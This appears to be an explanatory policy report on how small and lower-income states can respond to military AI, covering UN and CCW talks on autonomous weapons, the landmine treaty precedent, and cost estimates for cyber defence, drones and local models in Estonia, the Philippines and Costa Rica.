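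A small state without frontier AI should believe a leading AI state's promise of protection mainly when the leading state has its own reasons to keep it, such as a rival that would gain allies if it didn't. The small state can also ask for help that it would keep if relations went bad. Interceptors in its warehouses, trained crews and a copy of the software on its own servers would still work if the leading state broke its promise, at least until they needed replacing.

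## Rules on military AI at the United Nations

A small state acting alone can rarely hold a powerful one to a promise, but it can join others in pressing for rules that bind every state that accepts them. Governments discuss rules for military AI in several forums, which cover different uses of AI and make decisions in different ways.

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and incendiary bombs. Its 128 parties have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than ten years. They decide by consensus, so one government can block any decision. The UN General Assembly passes resolutions by majority, but they aren't binding. The REAIM summits, on responsible AI in the military domain, take place outside the UN, and each government chooses whether to endorse the closing document. Separate UN talks deal with hacking by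 states.

| Forum | What it covers | How it decides | Latest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCW | Autonomous weapons | Consensus of 128 parties | Two more years of talks, agreed November 2026 |
| General Assembly, autonomous weapons | Autonomous weapons | Majority vote, not binding | 163 in favour, October 2026 |
| General Assembly, military AI | Military AI in general, including targeting software | Majority vote, not binding | 167 in favour, December 2025 |
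| REAIM summits | Military AI in general | Voluntary endorsement | 35 endorsements, February 2026 |
| UN cyber talks | Hacking by states, with or without AI | Consensus on voluntary norms | A permanent forum, agreed 2025 |

### Votes and endorsements

The UN General Assembly has voted on autonomous weapons every autumn since 2023. In October 2026, 163 of the UN's 193 members voted for the resolution, according to *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, an announcement by Stop Killer Robots, the main international campaign for a ban.

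The October vote took place in the First Committee, where all members consider disarmament before the full Assembly votes, usually in December. Support there has changed little. Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) recorded 161 votes in favour, 3 against and 13 abstentions. Its *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) recorded 156 in favour, 5 against and 8 abstentions. The full UN General Assembly then adopted *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. Eight more states voted than in the committee, and support also rose by eight, so the increase probably came from better attendance. The difference between 156 and 163 may not mean much either.

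Voting for these resolutions commits a government to very little. In 2025 the UN General Assembly only called on CCW parties to work towards completing the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". The 2024 resolution had a more practical effect because it set up talks in New York that every UN member could attend. At least 65 members, many of them small states, are outside the CCW.

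The resolutions on AI in the military domain are broad and cover targeting systems like Maven and Lavender. According to the United Nations record of the December 2025 vote, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against the resolution, while Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia abstained. Less than three months later, Iran became a target of AI-assisted American strikes. The United States had supported a similar resolution in 2024, but American diplomats now objected that the new one could lead towards global governance of military AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The 2025 resolution only set up three days of informal talks in Geneva in 2026.

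A government may vote against a resolution whose aim it shares. In the same session, the Assembly demanded that humans keep control of nuclear command systems that use AI. The United States and Britain voted against this, though both had already said that people would make decisions about nuclear weapons.

Support for REAIM has fallen much further. About 60 countries endorsed the closing documents of the 2023 summit in The Hague and the 2024 summit in Seoul. Only 35 endorsed the one from A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, and neither the United States nor China did. In *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, Horowitz and Kahn attribute the drop to growing divisions between governments, especially between the United States and Europe. The documents mostly contain modest commitments, such as using AI in ways that comply with the law of war, so countries probably held back more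 because they were wary of offending the United States than because they objected to the content.

Horowitz and Kahn want middle powers to continue the REAIM summits whether or not the great powers take part. They think REAIM could teach armed forces to use AI safely and take over some of the training the United States had organised under its own declaration on military AI. Such training might help a small army more than another statement of principles, since the army may soon buy AI tools without having anyone on its staff who knows how to test them.

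All UN members have already endorsed eleven cyber norms, which a group of government experts recommended in 2015. States should not, for example, damage another country's critical infrastructure or attack the teams that respond to cyber emergencies. The norms apply whether a person or an AI agent carries out the attack. Singapore chaired the UN cyber working group that agreed in 2025 to create a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism. The United States joined the consensus but insisted in its *Explanation of vote* that the forum must not add exorbitant costs to the UN budget.

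These norms are voluntary, and states have continued to break into one another's networks. A small country may find the UN's directory of contact points more useful, because it lists whom to call when an attack passes through servers in another country. But under the norms, a state should not knowingly let others use its territory for such attacks, and a government with only a few security technicians may struggle to stop even the attacks it knows about.

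### How the CCW talks reached November 2026

CCW parties can add protocols on particular weapons, and each party chooses which protocols to join. In 1995 they banned lasers designed to blind people, before any army had used them widely. The United States, Russia and China all joined that protocol later. Consensus can therefore produce a ban when the strongest armed forces don't much want the weapon, but several of them do want autonomous weapons.

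A formal expert group has discussed autonomous weapons since 2017. It agreed on eleven guiding principles but made little progress towards new law before the 2021 review conference. Switzerland (2021), speaking for a group that included Norway, South Africa and Sweden, told the conference that the outcome had "disappointed us deeply".

In 2023 the parties told the experts to formulate elements of an instrument, without deciding in advance whether it would be binding. The Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* notes that this was the group's first three-year mandate, and that the parties hoped the group would finish before the end of 2025. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, prepared a draft known as the rolling text. Reaching Critical Will (2025), which monitors disarmament talks, reports that in September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate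 on the basis of this draft.

The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross had asked for much faster progress. The UN disarmament office's *Briefing by the Chair of the CCW GGE on LAWS* confirms that they wanted governments to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The Associated Press describes this as a deadline for starting negotiations, which makes the delay look smaller than it is. In den Bosch told Le Poidevin (2026) of Reuters in March that governments would realistically miss the deadline.

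The expert group adopted its final report by consensus in early September. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described the report as a first step towards possible treaty talks because it defined the weapons. Campaigners were already accusing leading countries of stalling.

### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

Before the review conference opened on 16 November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a legally binding protocol, with talks to finish by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the best account of what followed. Its verdict is partisan, since its publisher, Lex International, campaigns for a treaty, but the legal news site Jurist and the Associated Press describe the same outcome.

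Russia blocked the agenda on the first day in a dispute over the rights of observers, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). In a video message, Guterres urged delegates from more than 120 countries to move towards negotiating a binding instrument, according to Deen's *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (2026).

A clear majority backed the seven countries' proposal early in the week, and a dozen wanted to finish in one year. By midweek, Stop Killer Robots put the number of supporters at 98 in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist describes the 98 more cautiously, as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one. If all 98 were CCW parties, they made up 77 per cent of the membership, but under the consensus rule a single objection could still block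 adoption.

By Thursday evening, delegates had put every operative part of the proposal in square brackets, which mark wording that they haven't agreed on. The talks continued behind closed doors on Friday and through the night, and the text became weaker in several steps:

| Time | Main proposal |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
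| Friday night | A protocol, then an instrument presumed to be a protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| By 3:30 on Saturday | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Nobody seemed sure what a "framework protocol" was. Russia reportedly objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" even after the sponsors had stopped insisting on a treaty. The head of its delegation reportedly said Moscow had sent no instructions allowing any negotiations. The final text included neither term.

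The expert group will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028 and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The CCW parties must then agree by consensus on what to adopt. Any party, including Russia or the United States, can therefore block a treaty in the expert group or at the later meeting of the parties.

The loss of the word "negotiate" probably matters less than the headlines suggest. In 2019, on Russia's initiative, the General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the committee produced a binding treaty in 2024. But its mandate called for a convention from the start and its rules allowed a vote if consensus failed, neither of which is true of the CCW group.

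### The American, Russian and Swiss positions

The United States preferred voluntary norms to a treaty. Russia argued that international humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons, and that any talks must balance humanitarian concerns with states' defence interests. Both countries are developing these weapons, so they also have an interest in avoiding limits on them. *Diese vier Staaten blockieren Killerroboter-Verbot* (2026), in the Austrian newspaper Heute, named India and Israel as opponents of binding rules too, so support from Russia and the United States might not have been enough to secure a treaty.

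Russia is right that existing law applies to autonomous weapons, but that law doesn't specify how much human judgement an attack requires. Suppose a commander sends out a drone to search 50 square kilometres for six hours and attack any armoured vehicle it finds. By the fifth hour, refugees may have reached the area, and there may be nobody watching. A protocol could limit how far and how long such a weapon may search, or require that a person be able to call it back. Most governments at the conference thought the laws of war needed such an addition, because the drafters of those laws did not have automated targeting in mind.

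Switzerland's ambassador, Julien Thöni, chaired the conference. He and his foreign ministry defended the result as a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of talks, and pointed out that the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, also called it a significant achievement, but acknowledged that people could see it positively or negatively, according to Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

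The Swiss view has some basis. The new mandate is for an instrument, whereas the previous one was for elements of one. It also keeps the United States and Russia in the talks, which might have ended if the conference had not agreed on a mandate. But this is a small gain for three years' work, and less than Switzerland had wanted. In 2025 it supported launching negotiations once the experts had finished, and said the rolling text already largely fulfilled their mandate.

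The Red Cross said it regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. In Austria, all parties on parliament's foreign affairs committee backed a binding ban nine days after the conference. APA-OTS's *Österreich fordert Verbot autonomer Waffensysteme und Freilassung politischer Gefangener in Belarus* (2026) reports that the parties want to ban autonomous weapons that choose targets and use force without human control, and to regulate all others. The Greens also wanted a national ban, to make Austria's position more credible. A member of the governing People's Party replied that there were concerns about acting alone.

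### What small states and regional groups have done

Latin America has organised more than any other region. In February 2023 Costa Rica, which abolished its army in 1948, hosted a conference where more than 30 Latin American and Caribbean states called for urgent negotiations on a binding treaty containing both prohibitions and regulations. Three of the seven sponsors in November 2026 were Latin American, and one of them, Panama, also has no army.

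The region doesn't always vote together. Argentina and Nicaragua abstained on the 2025 military AI resolution, for example. Brazil and Mexico have far larger diplomatic services than most of their neighbours, so their prominence is weak evidence of what a small state could do alone.

The Caribbean Community, a bloc of mostly small island states, also supported a binding treaty in a declaration it adopted in September 2023. A joint position helps countries that can't send an expert to every meeting. Caribbean states may have more to fear from criminal gangs with autonomous drones than from a foreign army. The 2025 General Assembly resolution reflects a similar concern, mentioning the spread of such weapons to "unauthorized recipients and non-State actors".

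In April 2024, Sierra Leone hosted a conference of West African states that also called for a treaty. Switzerland later mentioned the conference to the CCW experts as evidence that the subject concerned every region. Kenya co-hosted the 2024 REAIM summit. But no African state was among the seven sponsors in November 2026, and Burundi voted against the military AI resolution in 2025.

Very small states have also sponsored resolutions. The sponsors of the 2025 UN General Assembly draft on autonomous weapons included Costa Rica, Guatemala, Kiribati, Sierra Leone and Tonga. Kiribati, which has no army and about 130,000 people, has one vote in the General Assembly, the same as China.

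This work helped to create large majorities in New York, but it couldn't overcome a veto in Geneva. The CCW's procedures also favour large delegations. A government with a single diplomat in Geneva can't easily follow closed talks that run until 3:30 in the morning, or check the legal effect of each change in wording. Regional groups could share a lawyer who attends every session and advises all their members.

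### Whether pressing for rules is worth the effort

Diplomacy is cheap compared with weapons. If a week in Geneva costs $5,000 and the expert group keeps meeting twice a year, as it has since 2024, one diplomat could attend all four sessions in 2027 and 2028 for $20,000, the price of the cheapest Shahed drone. The diplomat's time may be worth more than the cost of the trips, since the same person probably also covers trade, health and human rights. Even so, a government can take part without giving up much defence.

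A treaty can also restrain countries that never join it. If it leads allies, suppliers and voters to see a weapon as shameful, a government that uses the weapon risks losing their support. Russia's opposition offers some evidence for this. It could have let others write a protocol and stayed out, but it worked through the night to remove the word "negotiate", presumably because it thought a treaty would cause it some trouble. It may also have wanted to avoid setting a precedent for other arms talks, so its opposition is only weak evidence that stigma would change what it does in war.

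How much a treaty would help a country depends on its likely enemy. A treaty would probably do little for a country that fears Russia, but it may do more for one that fears a neighbour of similar size, because the neighbour might sign. Most small states import their weapons, so a treaty that banned exports could also keep some weapons out of a region.

Unlike the industrial countries that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, most small states have little to bargain with. Their influence comes mainly from their votes and their ability to embarrass other governments.

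Compliance with a treaty would be difficult to verify, because a software update can quickly make a piloted drone autonomous. After an attack, the wreckage may not show whether a person chose the target. A treaty could require armed forces to record who approved each strike, but a government that had broken the rules would have good reason to hide or alter the record. The ban on landmines was easier to verify, since observers could watch countries destroy their stocks and could often identify the mines that injured people.

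An autonomous-weapons treaty would also leave out most of the AI used in the Iran war. The rolling text dealt with systems that "identify, select and engage" targets without human intervention, as Le Poidevin reported. That wording would probably exclude Maven and Lavender, since a person at least formally approves each strike. The treaty might even encourage armies to add a brief human approval to a system that otherwise works by itself.

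States that worry most about rapid targeting therefore have reason to work harder on the resolutions on military AI. They could ask for a minimum standard of review, such as requiring a person to see recent evidence about a building before approving an attack on it. That would address errors like the one at the Minab school. However, these resolutions have produced only discussions, which the United States opposed.

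A badly drafted ban could also take away weapons that weaker states need. Ukrainian drones that follow a target chosen by a pilot would still be legal under most proposals. But jamming gives armies a reason to let drones find their own targets, and a small army with few pilots has an even stronger reason. Air defence software may also have to launch interceptors at a wave of drones faster than people can approve each one. Under a broad definition, even a sea mine might count as an autonomous weapon, because it attacks passing ships without anyone choosing them.

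Since 2021 the Red Cross has proposed rules that avoid much of this problem. They would ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users can't sufficiently understand or predict. They would allow others under limits on targets, time, place and scale. A small state could still use a drone that recognises landing craft off an evacuated beach, or an interceptor that attacks incoming Shahed drones. It couldn't release drones over a town to hunt for enemy soldiers. These rules would be a reasonable compromise for most small states, although the ban on targeting people could still put an army that expects to face infantry at a disadvantage.

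### The landmine treaty

Supporters of a treaty often cite the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, which also began with a failure in the CCW. In 1996 the parties tightened the rules on landmines but couldn't agree on a ban. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to come back to Ottawa to sign one by the end of 1997. They agreed on the final text in Oslo under rules that allowed a two-thirds vote, and 122 states signed the treaty in December 1997.

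The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan did not join the Mine Ban Treaty, but it still had a large effect. Its members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and the legal trade has almost disappeared. Recorded casualties from mines and other leftover explosives fell from about 9,000 in 1999 to fewer than 4,000 in 2013. The United States hardly used anti-personnel mines for decades after 1991. This is fairly good evidence that stigma can influence a country that hasn't signed, though many American officers also thought the mines had limited military value.

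The effect was weaker where the mines seemed more useful. Russia has laid enormous numbers of them in Ukraine, and in 2024 the United States agreed to supply some to the Ukrainians. Global casualties rose above 6,000 again that year. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would leave the treaty because they feared a Russian invasion. Withdrawal takes six months, so Finland and Poland formally left in early 2026.

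These five governments had accepted a ban while the danger seemed low, although Russia, their main potential enemy, had never joined. They later decided that giving up a cheap defensive weapon was too dangerous. A country in a similar position might make the same decision about autonomous drones, or refuse to join a treaty at all. But only about 3 per cent of the members left, and Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed.

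If a member is fighting a war when the treaty's six-month withdrawal period ends, it remains bound until the conflict is over. In 2025, Ukraine announced that it was suspending its obligations instead of withdrawing, although the treaty contains no such option and other members objected. A small state should read a withdrawal clause like this carefully before it signs, because it may want to leave during a war.

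The landmine campaign had an advantage that campaigners against autonomous weapons lack. Doctors could show the public thousands of people who had lost legs, and no one doubted that mines were responsible. According to activists cited by the Associated Press, some drones have already struck targets independently, but such use is not yet widespread. Limited use may make a ban easier to accept, since fewer armies depend on the weapons, but it also means that politicians feel less public pressure to hurry.

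### What a treaty outside the CCW would need

Løvold concludes that states serious about controlling these weapons must now go elsewhere. They would first need a government willing to invite the others, pay for meetings and accept some American displeasure. Austria is an obvious candidate, given its parliament's support and the conference it hosted in Vienna in 2024. It would also need partners in Africa, Asia and Latin America, or opponents could dismiss the effort as a European project.

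National laws can help start the process toward a treaty. Belgium banned anti-personnel mines in 1995, before any treaty did. The Austrian Greens' proposal follows a similar logic. A small country with no autonomous weapons could pass such a law without giving up anything it owns, but the law should still allow interceptors that the country may want to buy later.

The sponsors could invite interested states directly, as Canada did, or ask the General Assembly to call a conference. The Assembly route lets every UN member take part and makes it harder to accuse the organisers of excluding anyone. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on a treaty regulating the arms trade, and the Assembly adopted the same text by vote within a week. In 2017 a UN conference adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons with 122 votes in favour. No nuclear-armed state has joined that treaty, which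 shows that a large majority can achieve little if every government that owns the weapon stays away.

The conference would also need voting rules that don't give each participant a veto. If 120 states attended and a two-thirds majority was enough, 80 could adopt a text. The 98 states counted in November would be enough, but many may support binding rules only within the CCW. In 2025, for example, Switzerland considered the CCW the most suitable forum. Members of American-led alliances would also want a clause that lets them keep operating alongside US forces that use weapons the treaty bans. The 2008 treaty on cluster bombs has a clause of this kind.

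Some states that make or export armed drones would have to join. South Korea, Turkey and Ukraine would each add more to a treaty than several countries that neither build such weapons nor expect to buy them. All three are unlikely to accept a complete ban, so the sponsors would probably have to settle for something close to the Red Cross rules. The text would also need to define human control precisely, or a government could claim to comply because someone had pressed a button without looking at the target.

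The new CCW mandate makes it harder to start treaty negotiations elsewhere, because reluctant governments can now say that everyone should wait until 2028. Supporters of a treaty could keep attending the CCW talks while they prepare a separate conference. They could test support for the conference in October 2027 by proposing a First Committee vote on convening it.

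## What small and lower-income states can afford

Sending a diplomat to Geneva takes almost nothing from a defence budget. The other options compete for the same money and often for the same few trained people. A country of a million people may have only a few dozen good network-security specialists, and its banks compete with its army to hire them.

The table gives order-of-magnitude cost estimates for a state of about five million people, built up from the prices of individual items rather than from published programme costs.

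| Option | Money | Skilled people | Time to build | Dependence on others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic network security | $3 million to $10 million a year | 30 to 60 technicians | Months | Low |
| Hiding, dispersal and decoys | $5 million to $50 million, far more with tunnels | Few specialists, but every unit must practise | Months, or years for tunnels | Low |
| A local open-weight model | $2 million to $3 million for computers, plus staff | 10 to 20 engineers | Six months to a year | Foreign chips and new models |
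| Interceptors and short-range drones | $20 million to $200 million | Hundreds or thousands of crew members | One to three years | Imported parts |
| Long-range drones and missiles | $10 million to $1 billion | Dozens to hundreds | Two to five years | Usually a foreign seller |
| An alliance | Little directly, but the ally may expect bases or purchases | Planners and liaison officers | Years | Very high |
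| Diplomacy at the UN | Under $1 million a year | Two to five diplomats and lawyers | Years | Other states must agree |

A government that expects a crisis within a year can finish only the first two or three of these in time. They are also among the cheapest, and the government can start them without anyone's permission.

### What small states have done with military AI

The defence scholar Michael Raska, in *AI in Defence Strategies of Small States*, a study for the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, thinks small and middle powers could benefit from AI despite the American and Chinese lead. But he thinks small states find it particularly hard to fit AI into their armed forces, because the result depends on how those forces manage the technology.

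Singapore started by reorganising its armed forces. In 2022 it created a Digital and Intelligence Service with the same rank as its army, navy and air force, according to its then defence minister, Ng (2025), in *Remarks By Minister For Defence Dr Ng Eng Hen*. It also set up a joint AI laboratory with France and signed a statement on AI cooperation with the United States. A separate service gives programmers their own commanders and promotions, so they don't have to compete with pilots for status. But Singapore budgeted S$23.4 billion for defence in 2025, and few small states could pay for a fourth service. Singapore hasn't fought a war with its AI systems, so outsiders don't know how well they work.

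Estonia published its first defence AI strategy in March 2025 and plans to spend 30 to 50 per cent of its annual defence research budget on AI. In the RAND Europe study *Small State, Digital Giant*, Huismans, Lucas and colleagues (2026) found that the country's success with online public services had not fully carried over to its armed forces. The defence ministry listed low AI expertise as a lasting problem. Microsoft commissioned the study, but these findings give little reason to buy more software.

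South-East Asian governments have mostly worked on cooperation. ASEAN's defence ministers issued a joint statement on AI in February 2025, and *AI in Defence* (Abdul Rahman, 2025) considers how they should follow it up. In July 2026 Singapore was preparing to host the first ASEAN Regional Cyber Exercise (CNA, *Singapore warns technology becoming 'actor in its own right'*, 2026). Exercises like this suit a group with territorial disputes between its members, because members can practise together without sharing secrets about their own networks.

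There is much less public evidence from Africa. RSIS's *The Strategic Use of Artificial Intelligence by Small States* (2025) describes a collection of small states' AI strategies that Rwanda and Singapore launched, but civilian strategies show little about armies. Several African armies fly imported armed drones. Journalists and human rights groups have documented the strikes, but much less is public about the software or the crews' training.

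Only three Pacific island countries, Fiji, Papua New Guinea and Tonga, have regular armed forces, so the best evidence from the region concerns cyberattacks. In November 2022 an attack shut down most of Vanuatu's government systems for weeks, and officials went back to paper and private email accounts. The Forge, an Australian military publication, explains that small states are more exposed because they lack spare systems and the ability to retaliate. Advice for the poorest states relies heavily on experience from Estonia and Singapore, which started with money and trained people.

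### Estonia with €2.2 billion

Estonia plans to spend €2.2 billion on defence in 2027, including €632 million (29 per cent of the total) for ammunition and €100 million (less than 5 per cent) for developing uncrewed aircraft, according to Daily Baltic's *Estonia sets next year's defence budget at 2.2 billion euros* (2026).

If Estonia spent the whole €100 million on simple attack drones at €450 each, it would get about 222,000. Its border with Russia is 294 kilometres long. If it used as many drones per kilometre as Ukraine reportedly produces for each kilometre of its front, it would use about 6,700 a day, and the stock would last 33 days. If half the money went on crews, radios and spare parts, as it probably should, the stock would last about 16 days. Much of the border runs through lakes and rivers, which would make the drones last longer. Two or three weeks is useful to a country that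 expects NATO reinforcements, but a state without allies would need a factory that could keep working during the war.

Estonia is also prepared to spend more than €1 billion on defence against ballistic missiles, according to Militarnyi's *Estonia Plans €1+ Billion Investment in Ballistic Missile Defense*, although the smallest option would cost several hundred million. That is ten years of drone spending. The smallest option may still be worth buying, because allied troops would arrive through a few ports and airfields that cheap interceptors can't protect from ballistic missiles. A sensible order would be to buy ammunition first, then fund crews and low-level air defence, and then buy one long-range battery. Estonia is already close to this, since Army Recognition reports that it is shifting investment from heavy armour to detection, interception and long-range strike.

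Poorer countries could copy two of Estonia's cheaper measures. After cyberattacks in 2007, Estonia formed a volunteer cyber unit, whose members improve skills they can use in their ordinary jobs. If 200 volunteers each gave ten days a year, the state would gain roughly the work of nine full-time specialists. Estonia also keeps copies of vital data in a secure centre in Luxembourg, which can run essential services even if an enemy occupies Estonian cities. Some states lack what these measures require, which is volunteers who trust the government and a friendly country willing to host its data.

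Small states can also share some costs. GCSP (2026), a study from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, distinguishes three ways small states shape European defence: trying out new methods, supplying industry and influencing institutions. It tests these on the EU's proposed "Drone Wall". A country outside the EU would have to find its own partners and money for such a project.

### The Philippines with 50 billion pesos

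The Philippines is a large country, with more than 110 million people, but the World Bank still classed it as lower-middle-income in 2025. It also faces Chinese ships in waters that both countries claim. The defence department's proposed 2027 budget is 326.9 billion pesos, according to Radyo Pilipinas' *Panukalang 2027 budget ng Department of National Defense* (2026). That is about $5.4 billion at the exchange rate in Interaksyon's *Marcos proposes P7.2 trillion budget for 2027* (2026).

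The Philippine armed forces asked for 134 billion pesos for modernisation in 2027, and the government proposed 50 billion ($820 million), according to Radyo Pilipinas' *Panukalang ₱50-B alokasyon para sa AFP Modernization sa 2027 budget* (2026). The Philippines paid about 28 billion pesos for two corvettes in 2021 and 19 billion for three batteries of BrahMos anti-ship missiles in 2022. Repeating those two purchases at the old prices would leave about 3 billion pesos of the proposed budget for all other modernisation. The country plans to buy drones and more corvettes, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Philippines seeks to expand drone capabilities in military modernization push*.

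With a fifth of the modernisation money, 10 billion pesos ($164 million), the armed forces could buy something like this. All the figures are estimates.

| Purchase | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Shelters, decoys and extra launch sites for the missile batteries | $30 million |
| 40 coastal posts with radar, cameras and backup radios | $40 million |
| Security for military networks | $14 million |
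| 5,000 interceptor drones and their control stations | $20 million |
| 200 long-range attack drones | $10 million |
| Crews, spare parts and exercises for three years | $50 million |

The shelters should come first, because without them an enemy might destroy all three BrahMos batteries on the first morning. They would cost about 8 per cent of what the country paid for the batteries. The coastal posts come next, because somebody has to find targets for the missiles. The list leaves out short-range attack drones because most of them couldn't reach a ship at the distance from which it would bombard the coast.

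The money would do little about the most frequent problem, which is Chinese coast guard ships and fishing boats crowding out Filipino ones. Javier proposed a stronger coast guard, but the Philippine Coast Guard is part of the transport department and has a separate budget. A government that compares only the options within its defence ministry may overlook the one it needs most.

A much poorer army would have to drop whole items from this budget rather than divide every figure by ten, because even one team of technicians and one working radar have a minimum cost. It could drop the long-range drones first, especially if it has no way to find targets for them.

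### Costa Rica with no defence budget

Costa Rica has had no army since 1948 and has no military budget. When Nicaraguan troops occupied a small area of wetland on the border in 2010, Costa Rica took the dispute to the International Court of Justice, which ruled in its favour in 2015. This worked partly because Nicaragua accepted the court's jurisdiction and the land was nearly empty. A five-year court case would be too slow if foreign troops occupied the capital.

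Suppose Costa Rica spent $10 million a year, a little under $2 per inhabitant, on protection against AI-enabled threats. Roughly $3 million would pay for 50 technicians, and another $1 million would buy login keys for the 20,000 officials with access to sensitive systems. Backups, including a copy abroad, would cost about $2.5 million, and network monitoring with outside emergency help about $1.5 million. The remaining $2 million would cover small surveillance drones for the border police, practice at running ports and power stations by hand, and five diplomats and lawyers.

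Costa Rica should fund the technicians and login keys first, since ransomware has already caused a national emergency there, while the 2010 incursion was confined to a nearly empty wetland. Ten million dollars would also buy 20,000 simple attack drones for fighting an invasion, but they would make little sense because the country has no army to fly them.

Costa Rica is better off than many states without armies. At $2 a person, Kiribati would have $260,000. That would pay for about five technicians at $50,000 each, barely enough to keep one on duty day and night. Countries of this size need to share a security team or have a larger country provide one.

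### Tools without operators

A state can spend its equipment budget and gain very little if it lacks the people to use what it buys. Suppose an army has 1,000 surveillance drones but only 40 crews, each able to fly five times a day, for a total of 200 daily flights. Another 1,000 drones would provide spares but no more flights, while 40 more crews would double the number of flights. If every flight records an hour of video, the army also needs 25 analysts who can each watch eight hours a day, or software that narrows down the footage and someone who can tell when the software is wrong.

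In December 2023 a Nigerian army drone killed at least 85 people at a religious gathering in the village of Tudun Biri because the army mistook them for militants. No public evidence suggests that AI chose the target. Faster software would not have helped without better information about who was there.

Raska (2026) warns in *Caught Between* that armed forces often "bolt" AI onto old ideas about war, then do the same things faster without asking whether they still work. Technology companies bring speed, but also commercial priorities and new dependence. Rich states face problems too. Steckler counts eight bottlenecks in the American armed forces.

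In a June 2026 commentary for RSIS, the technology founder Kelvin Goh argues that small states can no longer rely on buying systems after larger powers have perfected them. That approach still works for submarines and fighter aircraft, but drones and jamming equipment may change within weeks. The supplier will also adapt its product to its main customer's wars, which may differ greatly from the small state's. An army that only buys finished systems gradually loses the ability to judge them, and software may fail only in conditions the buyer never tested.

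Goh recommends a "minimum viable adaptive capacity", meaning enough engineers and legal freedom to change selected systems and return them to use. He doesn't estimate the cost, but thirty engineers at $60,000 each and a workshop costing $1 million a year would come to roughly $2.8 million a year. The legal freedom may be harder to get, because suppliers often forbid customers to alter their software. A small buyer should ask for that right before it signs, while it still has some bargaining power.

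Even a well-run ministry can have trouble spending on time. Estonia's then defence minister, Hanno Pevkur, said the country had carried out its whole 2025 procurement plan, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Estonia's defence capabilities will be strengthened this year* (2026). But opposition leader Urmas Reinsalu claimed that about €250 million of planned defence spending had slipped into 2027, according to Daily Baltic's *Reinsalu urges government to cut 2027 budget as deficit may reach 4.8%* (2026). That would be about a tenth of the €2.4 billion planned for 2026. Reinsalu presented the delay as a way to make the deficit look smaller, so it may not mean that the armed forces couldn't absorb the money.

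### Memory chips and the price of a local model

The 2026 shortage of memory chips has made local AI more expensive, because a model's parameters have to sit in fast memory while it runs. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits each. Storing them at 4 bits each cuts this to 1.4 terabytes, usually with some loss of quality. The computer also needs memory for each user's documents and questions.

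Higher memory prices raise the total price noticeably but not ruinously. If, for illustration, memory makes up a quarter of the cost of the machines and its price doubles, the $2 million to $3 million needed to run one copy of Kimi K3 becomes $2.5 million to $3.75 million. Delay may be a bigger problem, since chip makers have more reason to serve a cloud company that orders every month than a ministry that orders once a decade.

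Many jobs don't need a model this large. A model with 30 billion parameters takes up 15 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter and fits on a good desktop graphics card. It could translate documents or sort routine alerts, though it would be poor at finding unknown flaws. A small state could start with a model of this size and order larger machines jointly with its neighbours.

### When one option weakens another

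Javier points out that Western allies often give small states short-range, portable weapons because this carries less political risk. Such weapons are easy to hide in barns and flats, but an aggressor may not count them at all. A state can publish its budget to show that it is building up stocks without revealing where they are, as Estonia does for Russia with its €632 million for ammunition. But the same figures help an enemy estimate how long the state can fight.

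A state that goes digital has more to defend. Estonia recorded 6,515 cyber incidents with an impact in 2024, nearly twice as many as in 2023, and Huismans and colleagues note that its reliance on digital systems leaves it more open to disruption. A poor state that still keeps paper land records should be slow to discard them.

An alliance can limit whom else a state may deal with. Under a treaty in force since 2024, Australia promises to help Tuvalu, a country of about 10,000 people, if it is attacked. In return, Tuvalu needs Australia's agreement for any security arrangement with another state, including in cybersecurity and telecommunications. Tuvalu gets protection it could not buy, but would find it hard to present itself as neutral in a dispute between Australia and China. Singapore has kept more freedom by hosting both American and Chinese technology firms, an option mainly for countries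 that both sides want to invest in.

A government aligned with a major power can sometimes still take its own position at the UN. The Philippines has a defence treaty with the United States, yet it has supported binding rules on autonomous weapons and hosted a regional meeting about them in 2023. It would depend on American help in a war with China, so its position would become riskier if Washington began to punish allies for such views.

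The Philippines could weaken its case for those rules if the additional drones it plans to buy choose their own targets. Other governments would reasonably ask why it wants to ban weapons it is buying. Estonia may face a similar question, since the Estonian company Frankenburg Technologies is developing anti-drone missiles that it expects to target autonomously. A state can avoid most of this problem by buying only weapons it would allow others to have, such as interceptors that attack only other drones.

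### Defence systems turned on citizens

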